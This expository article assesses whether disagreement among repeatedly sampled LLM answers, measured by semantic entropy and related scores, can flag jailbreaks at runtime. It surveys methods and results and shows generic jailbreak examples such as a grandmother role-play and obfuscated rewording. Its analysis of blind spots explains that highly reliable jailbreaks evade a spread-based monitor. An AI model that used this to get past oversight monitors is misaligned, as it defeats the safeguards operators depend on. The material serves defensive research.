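# Can Disagreement Among Sampled Outputs Reveal a Jailbreak at Runtime?

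## What would a monitor based on repeated sampling be looking for?

Sampling-based jailbreak detection is a proposed safeguard for large language models. A monitor gives the model the same prompt several times, compares the meanings of the answers, and treats disagreement as a warning that the prompt may be an attempt to bypass the model's safety training. The method comes from research on factual errors, where disagreement among answers often accompanies mistakes. Its value against attacks is less settled, partly because researchers have used the same name for tests against different targets.

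### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. One early draw can change the rest of the answer, so a model may refuse a harmful request on one try and comply on the next, as Luo and Gowda (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*.

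Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose an answer can open with only two tokens, "Sorry" with probability 0.8 and "Sure" with probability 0.2. At temperature 1, these probabilities are unchanged. The probability of "Sure" rises to 0.33 at temperature 2, but falls to about 0.06 at 0.5 and roughly one in a million at 0.1. A monitor that samples at a very low temperature will therefore record almost no disagreement, whatever the prompt. However, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) found in *Semantic Uncertainty* that raising the temperature made answers to trivia questions less accurate as well as more varied, and their method worked best at an intermediate setting of 0.5.

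### Refusals, jailbreaks and monitors

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. The compliance probability, p, is the chance that a single sampled answer to a given prompt carries out the request instead. One sample gives little information about p. If p is 0.2, one sample will be a refusal four times out of five, but five samples will include at least one compliant answer about two times in three.

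A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Attackers reword the request, set it inside a role-play, or split it into steps that each look harmless. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains relatively high, and no single safeguard is reliable. The report describes a layered defense that combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters, and monitors.

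A runtime monitor scores each interaction while the model is in use, and can block it, log it or send it to a person for review. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists hardware, input prompts, the model's internal computations and its outputs as places where developers can attach monitors. Jailbreak detectors already screen millions of queries a day, according to Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, which examines five in production use, including OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 4. These five are classifiers that judge the content of a text. A monitor based on repeated sampling also checks outputs, but it compares several answers with one another and need not judge whether any of them is harmful.

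### From agreement to disagreement

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, randomly sampled 40 solutions to each problem from a model and took a majority vote over the final answers. They expected correct lines of reasoning, even when they differed, to reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting only works when answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers. Wang and colleagues suggested that the approach could extend to free text, given a good way to tell whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

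Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar supplied one the following year. They used a smaller language model to check whether two answers implied each other, grouped those that did into semantic clusters, and measured how the samples were spread across the clusters. Their measure, semantic entropy, is zero when every answer has the same meaning and grows as the answers spread across more meanings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it to detect confabulations, their word for wrong answers that change with the random draw. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names G12D.

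The jailbreak proposal uses the same measurement but draws a different conclusion from it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gives one of the plainest statements of the proposal, produced by a research pipeline run largely by AI agents. The agents proposed response inconsistency as a "zero-shot, black-box signal" of an attack, on the theory that a jailbreak sets a model's safety training against its training to follow instructions. In their example, a prompt asks the model to retell a grandmother's stories about making napalm, and the five sampled responses include refusals, compliance and hedged answers that present the material as fiction. This inconsistency produces a high score, so the monitor can stop the exchange before a harmful answer reaches the user.

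A spread monitor needs neither a list of known attacks nor labelled training examples. A filter that relies on such a list can fail on a new attack. The monitor uses only the text of the answers, so a company that reaches a model through another firm's interface could run one without seeing the model's internals. Work on factual questions gives some support for avoiding a trained classifier. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The classifier did worse when the new questions came from a different dataset than its training questions, and semantic entropy beat it in either case.

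The claim of "no training data" needs qualifying, because someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as having the same meaning, and how much spread should raise an alarm. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study of hallucinations, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) chose the similarity cutoff separately for each dataset, using held-out examples. An operator facing unknown kinds of attack has no obvious equivalent of those examples.

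In the University of Oxford's announcement, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), hallucination researcher Farquhar warned that the method will not catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic". A jailbreak that works on every try would be a failure of this kind.

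### Three things the monitor might detect

An operator might want the monitor to detect an attempted attack, an unsafe output, or a prompt that the model refuses only some of the time. Detecting an attempted attack tells the operator about the prompt and the person behind it, so the operator can warn or cut off the user even if the model refused. An unsafe output is a single answer that the operator wants to stop. Inconsistent refusal concerns the whole range of answers the model might give. In that case p is well away from both 0 and 1, so a model that refused in one sample could easily comply in the next, or the reverse.

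Suppose a user hides a request for nerve agent instructions inside a bedtime story, and the model refuses in all ten samples. The answers all mean the same thing, so the spread is zero and the monitor raises no alert. That is a miss if the monitor is meant to detect attempted attacks, but it is correct if the monitor is meant to detect unsafe outputs, since the model produced none.

The table below extends the exercise to other prompts. One is a hard benign prompt, a harmless request that resembles a harmful one in topic or wording, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process.

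| Prompt and ten sampled answers | Monitor | Target: attempted attack | Target: unsafe output | Target: undecided model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak; ten refusals | Silent | Miss | Correct | Correct |
| Jailbreak; ten compliant answers with the same content | Silent | Miss | Miss | Correct |
| Jailbreak; five refusals, five compliant answers | Alarm | Correct | Correct if the user would have received a compliant answer, otherwise a false alarm | Correct |
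| Hard benign prompt; five refusals, five helpful answers | Alarm | False alarm | False alarm | Correct |
| Request for a poem; ten different poems | Alarm | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |

Of these targets, spread comes closest to measuring the model's indecision, since it directly captures a mixture of refusals and compliance. It can still mislead, because ten good poems written for the same prompt also differ in meaning. An operator who wants to catch attacks or harmful answers is also assuming that indecision is a sign of them, which has to be tested empirically.

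Published tests use different targets. *The Consistency Confound*, the conference paper that came out of Trehan and Chopra's pipeline, counts a harmful prompt as a miss whenever the monitor fails to flag it, and attributes 73–97% of its misses to consistent, templated refusals. If the target had been unsafe output, the monitor would have been correct not to flag those refusals. Luo and Gowda label the answers instead, and treat an interaction as unsafe if any of the sampled answers is harmful. This is a strict version of the unsafe-output target because it counts answers that no user would have received.

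### Counting hits and false alarms

Four measures recur in this literature, and a made-up day of traffic is enough to define three of them. Suppose a monitor handles 1,000 interactions, of which 20 are jailbreak attempts and 980 are harmless. The model refuses 10 of the attempts on every sample, complies with 2 on every sample, and gives mixed answers to the other 8. The monitor flags those 8 attempts and 49 harmless interactions, for a total of 57 alarms.

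Recall is the share of target cases that the monitor flags. If the target is attempted attacks, recall is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 8 out of 57, or 14%. The false alarm rate (called the false-positive rate in most papers) is the share of harmless interactions that the monitor flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%.

The same monitor scores differently if the target is unsafe outputs. If 4 of the 8 mixed cases would have given the user a compliant answer, there are 6 unsafe outputs, including the 2 attempts that always succeed. The monitor flagged 4 of these 6, so recall rises to 67%. Precision falls to 4 out of 57, or 7%, because alarms on attacks that the model refused no longer count as hits.

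Precision also falls as attacks become rarer. With 2 attacks a day instead of 20, the same 40% recall and 5% false alarm rate would yield about one correct alarm for every 60 wrong ones. Pawar and colleagues note that false alarms use up limited human review time, so they report how many hallucinations each method catches when the false alarm rate is capped at fixed levels from 1% to 15%.

The fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no alarm threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose the score is self-consistency disagreement, the share of sampled answers that differ from the most common one. Three attacks score 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and four harmless prompts score 0.2, 0, 0 and 0,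 which makes twelve pairs. The first two attacks score above all four harmless prompts, which contributes eight. The third scores below one harmless prompt and ties with three, which adds one and a half. The AUROC is 9.5 divided by 12, or 0.79. Ties are common with only a handful of samples, because every prompt whose answers all agree scores zero.

On factual questions, Farquhar and colleagues found almost the same figure, with semantic entropy detecting wrong answers at an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. A detector with an AUROC in that range can still be of little practical use when positives are rare. Luo and Gowda tested a detector based on word frequencies on answers from Google's Gemma model, where only about 2% of cases were successful jailbreaks. Its AUROC was 0.670, but its precision averaged over all levels of recall was about 0.05. The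 test contained only four successful jailbreaks, so both numbers are uncertain, but a gap like this is expected when positives are rare.

AUROC also depends on which cases the researchers label positive, and changing that label can change the result substantially. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines a score computed inside the model before it writes anything. When the score was used to detect harmful intent, a property of the prompt, its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803 but stayed well above chance. The researchers then generated answers to harmful prompts in jailbreak wrappers and tested whether the same score ranked successful attacks above failed ones. The AUROC was 0.220, so successful attacks usually scored lower than failed ones. Because the score is computed from internal signals rather than disagreement among answers, this result doesn't show how a disagreement monitor would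 perform. It is still a reason to test such a monitor on both targets, since validating it on prompts labelled by intent doesn't show how it ranks the jailbreaks that work.

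## How is spread across sampled outputs calculated?

Most methods for measuring spread build on semantic entropy. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues set out its three steps: sampling, grouping and scoring. Farquhar and colleagues revised the scoring in 2024.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1. They also sampled one at temperature 0.1, treated it as the model's best answer, and checked whether it was correct. In a jailbreak monitor, the answer the user would receive replaces this extra sample.

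Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. The question counts as context, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as replies to "What is the capital of France?" "Paris, which lies on the Seine" entails "Paris", but "Paris" doesn't entail the longer answer, so the longer answer starts a new group.

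Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large for this, a small language model that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They ran it in both directions and merged two answers only if it returned entailment both times. They labelled 300 cases by hand and found that the model's groupings were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. Farquhar and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for the same task.

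The software takes the answers in order and compares each one with one member of each existing group. Ten answers need between 9 comparisons, if they all agree, and 45, if they all differ.

### From groups to a score

If the model's token probabilities are available, the probability of an answer s to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of a group c is the sum over the answers in it:

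p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), for all answers s in group c

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these group probabilities:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), for all groups c

The score is highest when every group has the same probability. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the formula with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, leaves groups of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

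In practice nobody can list every meaning a model might express, so the score has to be estimated from the groups that turn up in the sample. The 2023 paper used a simple average over those groups, where |C| is the number of groups:

SE(x) ≈ −(1/|C|) Σ ln p(Cᵢ | x)

This gives a rare group as much weight as a common one. Applied to the Paris example, it yields 1.20 nats, well above the true 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues weighted each group by its probability instead, after rescaling the probabilities of the observed groups so that they add up to one:

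SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(Cᵢ | x) ln P(Cᵢ | x)

This version gives 0.33 for the Paris example.

Long answers complicate any score based on token probabilities, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with every extra token. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.9. A 20-token refusal then has a probability of 0.12, and a 300-token compliant answer about 2 in 100 trillion. If a model gave five of each, the refusals would get nearly all the weight and the score would be close to zero, even though the model complied half the time. Both papers therefore describe length normalization, which averages the token log-probabilities instead of summing them. In this example, refusals and compliant answers would then count equally. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment has little theoretical justification, and Kuhn and colleagues found that it had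 a large effect on CoQA but none on TriviaQA.

When only the text is available, the monitor can use the share of the N answers that fall into a group as that group's probability. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy and found that it performed about as well as the one that uses token probabilities. It also avoids the length problem, since every sampled answer counts once.

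### Ten answers to one prompt

Suppose a monitor samples ten answers and finds five refusals, three compliant answers with the same content, and two hedged answers that also match each other. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the count-based score is:

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

The table compares this prompt with three others. The last column gives self-consistency disagreement.

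| Ten sampled answers | Groups | Semantic entropy (nats) | Self-consistency disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five refusals, three compliant answers, two hedged answers | 3 | 1.03 | 0.5 |
| Ten refusals | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten identical harmful answers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten different harmless poems | 10 | 2.30 | 0.9 |

The poems score ln 10, the maximum for ten samples, while the ten harmful answers score zero, the same as the ten refusals. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so the score contains no information about harm. Swapping the labels "refusal" and "compliant" in the first row would leave its score at 1.03. Any alarm threshold low enough to flag the first prompt also flags the poems, and no threshold can separate the ten refusals from the ten harmful answers.

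### Simpler measures, and scores for a single answer

Self-consistency disagreement is easier to calculate than semantic entropy, but it ignores how the minority answers are distributed. It is 0.5 for five refusals and five matching compliant answers, and also for five refusals and five answers that all differ from one another. Semantic entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 1.50 nats in the second.

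Grouping can be much simpler when answers come in a fixed format. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) extracted the final number or chosen letter from each response and calculated entropy over those. Free-text answers to harmful requests don't allow this shortcut.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, scores one particular response by checking it against other responses sampled for the same prompt. Content that the other samples don't support counts as a likely hallucination. There are several ways to make the comparison, and *SelfCheck-Eval* describes a simple one based on word frequencies. It pools the words of all the responses and estimates the probability of each word as

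(count + 1) / (total words + vocabulary size)

Words with similar meanings share their probability, and a word that is rare across the pool raises the score of the response containing it. Because each response has its own score, a monitor could pick out a single compliant answer among nine refusals. A single refusal among nine compliant answers would stand out in the same way.

Another option is average embedding distance. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings, s, is 1 when they point in the same direction. The distance between them is 1 − s, and the spread is the average distance over all pairs of answers. A variant called CoCoA measures only the delivered answer's distance from the samples, then multiplies it by a token-based measure of the model's uncertainty about that answer. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, CoCoA ranked first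 or tied for first in 7 of 26 combinations of model and dataset.

### Replacing hard groups with degrees of similarity

Semantic entropy classifies every pair of answers as having either the same meaning or different meanings, which can be too crude. For example, a model might refuse a prompt all ten times, with three refusals citing the law, three citing safety and four recommending a helpline. A strict entailment test may split these refusals into three groups and produce a score of 1.09 nats, slightly higher than the mixed prompt's score in the table.

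Several newer measures account for how similar the answers are. Kernel language entropy, from 2024, takes a table of similarities between all pairs of answers, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to one, and applies the entropy formula to the table's eigenvalues, which indicate how many distinct patterns the similarities contain. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 0 for identical answers, 0.33 for a similarity of 0.8, and 0.69 for unrelated answers. Hard grouping would score the pair with similarity 0.8 as either 0 or 0.69. Semantic nearest neighbor entropy, from 2025, also avoids groups and uses each answer's similarity to its neighbors.

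*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced structural entropy, which accounts for groups within groups. An entailment model estimates how likely each answer is to entail each other answer, with "neutral" counting half. These estimates become the probabilities of a random walk from answer to answer. An algorithm then arranges the answers in the nested tree that allows the shortest description of the walk. Answers that form clear nested groups allow a short description and score low. In the refusal example, the three kinds of refusal could sit together on one branch.

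Zhao and colleagues compared these measures on five sets of short factual questions, with ten samples per question. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Model | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Kernel language entropy | Structural entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
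| Qwen-3-30B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Structural entropy did best on average with every model, but it beat kernel entropy by only 0.01 to 0.04. SelfCheckGPT, an older method, matched or beat semantic entropy throughout.

The performance of graded measures can still vary between models. When Pawar and colleagues tested an eigenvalue-based score on summaries of financial texts, its AUROC was 0.750 with GPT-5.4 but 0.468 with GPT-4.1-mini. Standard semantic entropy stayed near 0.5 with both. The similarities between outputs evidently contained useful information about GPT-5.4's errors that hard grouping discarded, but an operator couldn't have assumed that the same score would work on another model.

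### Settings that move the score

The maximum score is ln N, where N is the number of samples, so an alarm threshold chosen for ten samples doesn't carry over to five, where the maximum is 1.61. Small samples also miss rare meanings. If a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, the true entropy is 0.33 nats, but ten samples will all be refusals 35% of the time and give a score of zero. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirmed that the count-based estimate tends to be too low.

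One correction estimates how many meanings exist in total, including any that the samples missed. For N answers in K observed groups, of which n₁ contain a single answer, the estimate is K × N / (N − n₁). Ten answers in groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1 give 4 × 10 / 8, or five meanings. The formula fails for the ten poems because every group has one member, which makes the denominator zero, so the correction then relies on a second estimate based on similarities. Used alone as a score, the estimated number of meanings detected wrong answers better than several more complex measures. The correction doesn't help when all the samples agree, because the estimate is then one meaning.

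More samples bring limited gains. Zhao and colleagues found diminishing returns after about five samples for short answers, and the best results at nine or ten for long ones. Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 samples. Ten gave the best average across six text datasets, but the best number varied by dataset.

Raising the sampling temperature makes outputs vary more, but some of the extra variation is unrelated to errors. Pawar and colleagues tested this with a trained classifier that combines semantic and token-based features. Its AUROC rose from 0.634 at temperature 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, but fell from 0.700 to 0.461 over the same range on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions.

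**Answer length.** Two-way entailment is harder to satisfy when answers are longer, because one extra detail can break it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where some answers dated the launch of a satellite television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the question. Ten long sets of harmful instructions could also fall into ten groups and score 2.30, as high as the poems, even if the model complied every time.

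The same researchers therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into individual claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and measured entropy over those answers and the original claim. This makes it possible to compare long texts across samples, but it adds several model calls for every claim.

Some systems group answers by embedding similarity instead of entailment. Pawar and colleagues chose similarity cutoffs from 0.80 to 0.95 for their datasets. The order of the answers can also change the score. Suppose the cutoff is 0.90, answer B has a similarity of 0.91 to both A and C, and A and C have a similarity of 0.85. If A comes first, B joins A's group and C starts a new one, for a score of 0.64. If B comes first, A and C both join B's group and the score is zero.

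Embeddings can place two texts close together because they share a topic and most of their words, even if one denies what the other asserts. "I can explain how to pick a lock" and "I can't explain how to pick a lock" differ by one word, but a monitor that groups them together can't tell compliance from refusal. An entailment model is better suited to this case because it has a separate label for contradiction. Embeddings can also miss small factual differences. In one test by Pawar and colleagues, models read amounts from handwritten checks, where a single misread digit makes the answer wrong but barely changes the embedding. Standard semantic entropy scored exactly 0.500 with GPT-5.4 on this test.

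### How well spread detects hallucinations

In an early test, Kuhn and colleagues used Meta's OPT model with 30 billion parameters to answer about 8,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and CoQA, sampling ten answers per question. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, while counting the groups gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 3.89 distinct answers to questions it got wrong and 1.89 to those it got right.

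Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 average of 0.790 covers 30 combinations of model and task, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models and 400 test questions per dataset. The average barely varied between model families, from 0.78 to 0.81. The alternatives scored much lower, with 0.698, for example, for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

Recent results are more mixed. In 2026, Pawar and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, on seven datasets. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, and on four of the datasets it was within 0.02 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. The main reason was that the sampled answers often agreed with each other. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had all their sampled answers in one group, which makes the score zero.

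Newer models may not be the only cause of the drop, because the studies also used different methods. Pawar's team grouped answers by embedding similarity, while Farquhar's used entailment. Farquhar's team also withheld the reference passages to make questions harder, whereas Pawar's supplied them for SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The datasets were also small, with 30 to 200 questions each. Zhao and colleagues followed the 2024 design more closely, using similar datasets and checking entailment with GPT-5-mini. In their comparison, semantic entropy averaged between 0.63 and 0.78.

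Splitting long answers into claims improved the results. Zhao and colleagues collected 7,407 claims, about a quarter of them false, from texts by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Count-based semantic entropy detected the false claims with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, and structural entropy with 0.81 to 0.86. SelfCheckGPT reached only 0.61 to 0.65.

Arana and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts each, with five samples per prompt. The AUROC of their answer entropy ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. By prompt type, it was 0.680 on math questions, 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.963 on prompts that set a formatting rule. The last figure is hard to interpret because the "answer" they extracted for those prompts was whether the output obeyed the rule, which was also their definition of a correct output.

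By their counts, 99 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model had some disagreement among the five samples, and 61 of those had a wrong majority answer. The other 421 had complete agreement, and 40 of those were wrong. An alarm triggered by any disagreement would therefore have had a recall of 60%, a precision of 62% and a false alarm rate of 9%.

### Errors that a model repeats

In those 40 cases, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times. Farquhar warned about consistent mistakes like these, which no measure of spread across the five answers could have detected.

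The number of errors that count as repeated depends on the sample size. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as self-consistent only if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's default answer. A wrong answer that the model gives 90% of the time will appear in all five samples 59% of the time, but in all 15 only 21% of the time. Some of the 40 errors might therefore have shown disagreement with a larger sample, but errors that the model makes every time would not.

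Comparing different models is one way around this. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, sampled answers from a small group of models of similar size. They measured how much less similar answers were between models than within one model, and added this gap to the usual measure of self-disagreement. In tests on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks with long answers, other models disagreed with a model's consistent answers more often when those answers were wrong. The combined score also ranked answers better than self-disagreement alone. The same approach might expose a jailbreak that works every time on one model, but only if the other models refuse it.

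All of these methods assume that correct answers tend to resemble one another and wrong ones tend to scatter. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, call this the consistency hypothesis and split it into three claims:

- A correct answer is more similar to other correct answers than a wrong answer is.
- Correct answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
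- A correct answer is more similar to the other samples in general than a wrong answer is.

Only the third is directly useful to a monitor, because it doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. The researchers tested all three on eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and translating questions into database queries. They drew 30 answers per prompt, five at each of six temperatures, and measured similarity mainly by the share of words two answers had in common.

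All three claims held on average in every dataset, and the first had the strongest support. The test somewhat favored the claims for question answering and summarization, where an answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference text, because answers that resemble the same reference also tend to resemble each other. The claims also held on the database task, which avoids this problem because a query counted as correct only if it returned the right result. Scoring each answer by its average similarity to the others detected correct answers with an AUROC of up to 0.85 on CoQA, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on the database task.

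An average over a dataset can hide many exceptions, though, and a monitor has to judge one prompt at a time. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a single prompt may not provide enough data for a meaningful statistical test. On two of the database datasets, they also found weaker support for all three claims in a model fine-tuned for the task than in one given only a few examples in its prompt. They suggest this is because fine-tuning makes a model's wrong answers less varied.

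## Why might a jailbreak make a model's answers disagree?

### The conflict hypothesis

The usual explanation is that a model's safety training conflicts with its training to follow instructions. When a harmful request is stated plainly, the safety training dominates and the model nearly always refuses. A jailbreak adds something that favors compliance, such as a role to play or an instruction to open with an agreeable phrase. If the two influences are about equally strong, the random draw of the first few tokens can decide whether the model refuses or complies.

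*From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreak research, traces this idea to Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, who called it competing objectives. They also described another cause of jailbreaks, mismatched generalization, in which a prompt is so unlike the examples used in safety training that the training has little effect on the model's answer. Competing objectives could make answers disagree, but mismatched generalization may not, because every sample may comply if nothing pushes the model to refuse.

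*JailbreakLens* (2024) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell harmful prompts from safe ones. The probes classified many jailbreak prompts as safe, and the model's likely first words were ones like "Sure" and "Here". For other jailbreak prompts, including some from an attack called PAIR, the model's likely first words still matched those for a harmful prompt. A conflict between complying and refusing is plausible for these prompts, but less so for the ones classified as safe.

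Even a real conflict produces disagreement only when neither side clearly wins. As a simplification, suppose the model chooses between complying and refusing in the same way as it chooses a token, and that complying has a lead of d on the logarithmic scale used for token scores. At temperature T, the compliance probability is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

With no lead, p is 0.5. At temperature 1, a lead of 2 raises p to 0.88 and a lead of 4.6 raises it to 0.99. Safety training still lowers the probability of an answer when the lead is 4.6, but it changes the outcome in only about one of every hundred samples.

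### A model with two outcomes

The consequences are easier to see if every answer counts as either a refusal or compliance and all other differences are ignored. The entropy is then

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It peaks at 0.69 nats when p is 0.5 and is zero when p is 0 or 1. A monitor that draws N samples records disagreement only if both outcomes turn up. All N answers comply with probability p^N and all N refuse with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of seeing both is

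1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

The last column of the table gives the chance of an alarm when the user receives a compliant answer. This chance is 1 − p⁴ if the user receives one of five samples and any disagreement among them raises an alarm.

| Compliance probability | Entropy (nats) | Both outcomes in 5 samples | Both outcomes in 10 samples | Compliant answers flagged, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 5% | 10% | Nearly 100% |
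| 0.1 | 0.33 | 41% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 94% | 99.8% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 41% | 65% | 34% |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 5% | 10% | 4% |

Spread is therefore largest when the model is equally likely to comply or refuse, and the most reliable jailbreaks produce the least of it. An attack that raises p, the probability that the model complies, from 0.01 to 0.5 makes the answers disagree much more often. If the attacker improves the prompt until p reaches 0.99, the spread falls back to where it started, which gives attackers a reason to prefer reliable prompts. Extra samples help only slowly, since at p = 0.99 the monitor needs 69 of them for an even chance of seeing at least one refusal.

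The last column shows that the monitor does better when p is low. If the model usually refuses a prompt, a compliant answer will almost always be sampled alongside at least one refusal. The monitor is therefore good at catching these occasional successes, but poor at catching a jailbreak that works nearly every time.

Real answers also differ in ways that have nothing to do with refusing. If no semantic cluster mixes refusals with compliant answers, the total entropy splits exactly into three parts:

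SE = H(p) + p × (entropy among compliant answers) + (1 − p) × (entropy among refusals)

Suppose the refusals all match but the compliant answers split evenly over four meanings, for an entropy of 1.39 nats. The total entropy is then 1.39 at p = 0.5 and 1.43 at p = 0.99, so the reliable jailbreak now scores slightly higher. As with the ten harmless poems scored earlier, the score is high because the request is open-ended, and it is not evidence of a conflict with safety training.

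### The first evidence

In *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) gave the first evidence linking jailbreaks to uncertainty. Meta's Llama 2 refused their three original requests, which were about building a bomb, spreading fake news and setting up a white supremacist website. They reworded each request with rarer words and more complicated sentences until the model was unlikely to refuse. Then they sampled 25 answers to each prompt from the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter chat models and calculated the entropy.

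Entropy rose in all six comparisons, to between 2.1 and 3.6 times its original level. For the bomb request, the larger model's average went from 90 to 247. When that model simplified the reworded prompt first, the average fell to 93. Simplification lowered the entropy in the other five cases too, though not always to the original level.

These results fit the conflict hypothesis less well than they seem to. The model refused the original requests and rarely refused the reworded ones, so p was presumably near 0 before the attack and near 1 after it. The two-outcome model predicts little spread in either case. In addition, a mixture of refusals and compliance adds at most 0.69 nats, far too little to explain a rise of more than 100.

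The way entropy was measured may also explain some of the increase. Steindl and colleagues calculated it over exact wordings, without grouping answers by meaning, and they mention no adjustment for length. Without that adjustment, longer answers usually score higher, so entropy may have risen partly because the model answered at length where it had previously refused.

### How often models waver on plain requests

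Later studies counted refusals and compliance directly, mostly for harmful requests without a jailbreak. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

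Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label, but a single differing answer out of 20 was enough to count. For only 7% to 12% of requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed. If partial answers count as refusals, the models gave mixed answers in 11.4% of cases on average.

Larsen also reports that at least one answer fully complied in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, or 13%. These figures imply that the models never fully complied in about 87% of cases, gave mixed answers in about 11%, and complied all 20 times in under 2%. Most plain harmful requests are therefore at the low end of the curve, and training that makes refusals more uniform would move more of them there. Disagreement should rise with p at that end, and Larsen found that, within each model, requests with higher compliance rates did have less stable answers, with rank correlations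 between −0.47 and −0.70.

Much of the inconsistency had little to do with how dangerous a request was. Of the 112 requests related to copyright, 89% had fewer than 16 matching labels, and 46% of the answers complied. None of the 15 requests about self-harm fell below 16. Larsen suggests that refusals become inconsistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. A monitor that looks for disagreement would flag many of these copyright requests even though nobody had tried to jailbreak the model.

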